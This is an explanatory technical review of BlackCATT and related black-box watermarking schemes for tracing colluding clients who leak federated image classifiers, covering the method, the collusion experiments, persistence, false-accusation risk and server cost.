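In a small example, a network has two paths from a trigger to the label "cat". Each path multiplies the signal by two weights in a row, and the cat score is the sum of the two outputs. The label "frog" always scores 3.

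| | Path 1 | Path 2 | Cat score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A's copy | 2 × 2 | 0 × 0 | 4 | cat |
| Client B's copy | 0 × 0 | 2 × 2 | 4 | cat |
| Average of the two | 1 × 1 | 1 × 1 | 2 | frog |

The server had assigned "cat" to both clients, but their merged copy outputs "frog". Each copy had memorised the trigger along a different path, and averaging halved every weight on both paths. With three weights per path, the cat score would fall to a quarter of its original value instead of half, so the damage can be worse in deeper networks. Averaging doesn't harm the main task in the same way, because all copies learn it from the same updates and so use largely the same weights for it.

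The share of triggers for which this happens is the marking-assumption violation rate:

$$\mathrm{MAV}=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[\hat y_i\notin\mathcal Y_{Ci}\big]$$

$T$ is the number of triggers, $\mathcal Y_{Ci}$ contains the colluders' labels for trigger $i$, and the bracket is 1 if the merged model's answer is not among those labels and 0 otherwise.

White-box marks are much easier to trace than black-box marks after clients average their copies. In their 2023 paper, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González also gave each client one of 1,000 perpendicular directions and trained that client's copy so that a secret projection of its weights pointed in that direction. If $c$ clients average their copies, the result should have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt c$ with each colluder's direction and about 0 with everyone else's. That is 0.71 for two colluders and 0.41 for six, so the tracer can identify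 the whole group. They therefore wanted the black-box mark to catch one colluder, which might give the owner enough evidence to get access to the weights and find the rest.

### From separately trained copies to a federation

The 2023 scheme marked copies that a single owner had trained separately, using a small four-layer network on MNIST. In *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics*, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González adapted the scheme to a federation of 100 clients, ten of whom trained in each round. The server kept a separate copy for each client and trained each copy on the same 1,000 random-noise triggers.

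The copies soon responded correctly to almost all their triggers, and the tracer identified every client that leaked an unaltered copy. But it missed 497 of 500 randomly chosen pairs of colluders and all 500 groups of six. It also missed 84% of single leakers who had trained their copies further and 72% of those who had pruned them. High trigger accuracy therefore did not show that the mark would survive even a simple attack.

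Very few of the network's neurons responded strongly to the triggers. This is probably because the clients' updates keep disturbing the neurons that matter for the main task, so the triggers rely on weak ones. To keep the network from relying on a few neurons, dropout was added during marking, switching off a random fifth of each layer's inputs. With dropout, the tracer missed none of the sampled collusions. When six clients merged their copies and then pruned 80% of the neurons, it needed 97 queries on average to accuse one of them.

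In a follow-up, *Collusion-resistant Black-box Watermarking in Federated Learning through Weight Relevance Analysis*, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González shrank the less important weights before each marking step so that the triggers would rely on the important ones. They measured importance in two ways, by a weight's size and by how little it varied between copies. Both generally reduced the number of queries in tests with up to ten colluders, though the second did less well when the colluders had trained the merged model further.

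All of this work used the same small network and handwritten digits. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues report that dropout did not make the marks resist collusion in larger networks.

### One round of BlackCATT

The server again keeps a separate copy of the model for every client. A round has five steps:

1. The server collects the locally trained models from the clients it has selected and averages the changes they made.
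2. It adds this average change to every client's copy, including the copies of clients that didn't take part.
3. It trains each copy on the shared triggers with that client's labels, and simulates mergers with other copies at the same time.
4. It adjusts the triggers slightly to make them easier to tell apart for the current copies.
5. It sends the copies back.

Step 2 keeps the marks from blending. If a weight is 0.80 in client A's copy and 0.76 in client B's, and the average change is 0.03, the new values are 0.83 and 0.79, which preserves the 0.04 gap that helps distinguish the copies. Federated averaging would have given both clients the same value.

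In step 3, the server picks five other clients for each client $j$ and averages $j$'s copy with each of theirs in turn. It then penalises a merged model that gives neither client's label. With $\mathrm{CE}(W_j,\theta)$ for the cross-entropy loss of a model $\theta$ on client $j$'s trigger labels, the total loss is

$$L_j=\mathrm{CE}(W_j,\theta_j)+\lambda\sum_{m}\min\Big(\mathrm{CE}\big(W_j,\tfrac{\theta_j+\theta_m}{2}\big),\ \mathrm{CE}\big(W_m,\tfrac{\theta_j+\theta_m}{2}\big)\Big)$$

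where the sum runs over the five other clients and $\lambda=0.1$. The minimum allows the merged model to settle on whichever label it already tends towards. If A's label is "cat" and B's is "ship", either will do, since both incriminate a colluder. (As printed, the formula compares losses over the whole trigger set, which would favour all of one client's labels at once. The accompanying explanation suggests a separate choice for each trigger.)

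Step 4 changes the trigger images instead of the weights. The server computes how each pixel affects the total loss over all clients and moves the pixel one brightness level in the direction that should lower the loss. (The printed update rule has the opposite sign, which would raise it.) Each pixel stays within 64 levels of its starting value, and the server keeps the new triggers only if they lower the loss. Because the triggers adapt to the copies, the copies can differ less and still produce different labels, and smaller differences interfere less with the main task.

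Even so, the copies gradually drift apart, and a change that improves one may harm another. This was most noticeable in ResNet18, whose batch normalisation layers use statistics that no longer suit every copy. For such networks, the server adds another penalty based on how far each copy's outputs on unrelated pictures are from those of the average of all copies. The main tests used 500 unlabelled paintings from WikiArt. Photographs closer to the clients' data worked about as well, so the server doesn't need to know much about what the clients are training on.

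Another possible defence is to alter each copy of the model so that merging copies ruins its accuracy. This can work for a finished product, but Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues reject it for federated learning, where each client's updates must remain useful in the other clients' copies.

### Missed colluders

The main experiments used 250 triggers and 20 clients with similar data, ten of which took part in each round. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues report most results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, generally with 100 random collusions per test.

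Plain marking, which uses no simulated mergers or adjusted triggers, identified lone leakers about as well as BlackCATT but failed when clients colluded. At the end of training, BlackCATT caught at least one member of every colluding pair for both networks. With five colluders, it missed 54% of the groups on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100.

The number of labels can explain much of this difference. Suppose the merged model obeys the marking assumption perfectly and answers each query with a random colluder's label. With ten equally likely labels, each of the five colluders gains an average of 0.6 per query, or 150 after 250 queries, just above the threshold of 141. BlackCATT's uneven probabilities reduce the average gain further. With 100 labels, the gain is about 2 per query, or roughly 500 in total, against a threshold of 313. A federation with few classes could compensate by using more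 triggers, because the expected score grows in proportion to their number while the threshold grows more slowly. With 500 triggers and ten labels, each colluder would average 300 against a threshold of 172.

The result didn't depend much on how the clients merged their copies. The server simulates only averages of two copies, but the tracer still caught most groups that had combined whole layers picked at random from their members' copies.

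Colluders can also alter the merged model. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues pruned it by various amounts and then trained it for five passes on all the colluders' data. Stronger pruning let more groups escape detection but also lowered the model's accuracy. Detection remained likely for up to three colluders on CIFAR-10 and up to four on CIFAR-100. Larger groups have an advantage because averaging more copies dilutes each mark further, and because they have more data to repair the model with. Five of the 20 clients, for example, hold a quarter of all the training data.

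By default, the triggers are slightly altered noise, which a thief could recognise and refuse to answer. Triggers that start from paintings and are allowed only a quarter as much adjustment are less conspicuous, but this version violated the marking assumption more often and slightly reduced the model's accuracy.

### Copies worth stealing before training ends

The BlackCATT paper requires fast convergence, meaning that the watermark must work before a copy of the model is worth stealing. This requirement comes from Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, who called it persistence.

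In the 2024 study, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González set a strict standard. Tracing should work as soon as the shared model outperforms what a client could train on its own data, because from then on the model is worth stealing. In their test with 100 clients and MNIST digits, this point came at 85.9% accuracy.

The BlackCATT paper instead treats the model as protected from the round in which the tracer misses about half of all colluding pairs, because a 50% risk of being caught may deter thieves who can't measure that risk. The idea comes from film piracy, where the owner can collect evidence from many leaked works over time, as Škorić and colleagues explain. It is less convincing for a federation, because a pair of clients may leak only one model.

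Trigger adjustment also complicates tracing, because the triggers at the end of training suit the final copies and the tracer doesn't know which round a leaked model came from. The table shows the share of groups that the tracer missed, first with the triggers from the round of the leak and then with the final ones.

| Leaked after round | Accuracy | Two colluders: triggers of that round / final triggers | Five colluders: triggers of that round / final triggers |
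|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 86.5% | 63% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 87.5% | 0% / 20% | 50% / 94% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 87.6% | 0% / 0% | 55% / 81% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,500 | 87.6% | 0% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100, 250 | 68.9% | 8% / 72% | 82% / 100% |
| CIFAR-100, 500 | 69.4% | 0% / 0% | 13% / 39% |
| CIFAR-100, 1,000 | 69.7% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 11% |
| CIFAR-100, 1,500 | 70.2% | 0% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, two clients who merge their copies after round 250 lose only 1.1 points of accuracy, and tracing with the final triggers never identifies them. The requirement of fast convergence is therefore not met here.

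Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues suggest freezing the triggers earlier or adjusting them more often. With five adjustments per round instead of one, ResNet18 reached the 50% mark after 125 rounds instead of 255, when the model's accuracy was 64.9% instead of 67.7%. Final triggers then missed 43% of the pairs that leaked after round 250, down from 72%. The best accuracy during training fell by one point, to 69.5%. (The figure of 255 rounds doesn't fit well with the 8% in the table for round 250, so the two tests probably come from different runs.)

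The server could also keep the old triggers. A set of 250 small colour images takes less than a megabyte, and using the right set would have reduced the missed pairs on CIFAR-100 from 72% to 8%. The tracer would have to try several sets, at up to 250 queries each, and lower $\varepsilon$ slightly to allow for the repeated tests.

### Can BlackCATT accuse the wrong client?

The accusation threshold is meant to keep each innocent client's chance of being accused to at most one in a million, but the proof assumes that a trigger picture is independent of the labels drawn for it. BlackCATT deliberately breaks this assumption when it adjusts the pictures. If most clients have the label "frog" for some noise pattern, the adjustment may make the pattern look slightly more like a frog to any classifier. An unrelated model might then also answer "frog", which would raise suspicion of the clients with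 that label even though the model did not come from them.

No innocent client was accused in the experiments at $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, but the tests were too small to detect errors that rare. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues therefore raised $\varepsilon$ to 10%, which lowers the threshold, and counted two kinds of mistake.

The first was naming an innocent client after a real leak. This never happened with one or two leakers. With five, it happened in 1% of cases for federations of 20 and 60 clients and in 4.2% for those of 40. When several clients passed the threshold, the tracer named the one with the highest score, which helps protect innocent clients as long as a guilty one scores higher.

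The second was accusing a client over a model that nobody had stolen. The tracer checked 250 unmarked ResNet18 models, trained on CIFAR-100, against a federation of 60 clients and accused a client in 21 cases (8.4%). That is well within the 10% limit, because the limit applies to each client separately, while the 8.4% counts accusations against any of the 60.

These results suggest that the dependence between triggers and labels is weak in ordinary cases. They don't show that the guarantee holds at a false-accusation rate of one in a million, where a slight dependence could matter much more. The guarantee also covers one client after a fixed number of queries, while the tracer checks all clients after every query. Adding the one-in-a-million rate over 20 clients and 250 queries gives a cautious upper limit of $20\times250\times10^{-6}=0.5\%$ on the chance of any false accusation.

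The assumption visibly failed in one case. The earlier studies had made all labels nearly equally likely for each trigger, which generally helped with tracing. When Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tried this setting in BlackCATT, the tracer sometimes accused particular innocent clients, mainly with VGG16 after colluders had heavily pruned and retrained the merged model. Little of the mark was left by then, so the model's outputs for the triggers depended on what it had learned from ordinary pictures, and they happened to match some clients' labels. More queries or a second test wouldn't clear these clients, because the same matches would recur. BlackCATT therefore uses less even label probabilities. But the description of the test at 10% doesn't mention pruned and retrained models, which are the most likely to lead to false accusations.

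### What it costs the server

In each round, the server runs 250 triggers through every client's copy and through five simulated mergers for each copy. For 20 clients, that is $20\times6\times250=30{,}000$ images, and adjusting the triggers takes about 30,000 more. If the clients divide the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 equally, the ten that take part process 25,000 in total. The server therefore does more than twice as much work as the clients, even without the penalty on drifting copies, whereas WAFFLE's server did less than 1% as much work as its clients.

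The work and storage grow in proportion to the number of copies. A thousand clients would require about three million image passes per round. In tests with up to 60 clients, larger federations also took more rounds to learn both the main task and the marks. However, tracing began to work at a lower model accuracy in these federations, as fast convergence requires.

Like TraMark and EmbTracker, BlackCATT requires an honest server. A dishonest server could frame a client or help colluders by telling them which labels to avoid. The server may not need to see individual updates, because step 1 uses only the average change. BlackCATT might therefore be compatible with secure aggregation if clients upload their changes instead of complete models.

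All the clients in these experiments had similar data. Uneven data would probably make the copies' updates less compatible, which is already a problem when the copies differ only in their marks. The scheme also needs a model that outputs labels. For image or text generators, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues suggest training a private classifier alongside the copies to turn each output into a label, but they haven't tested this.
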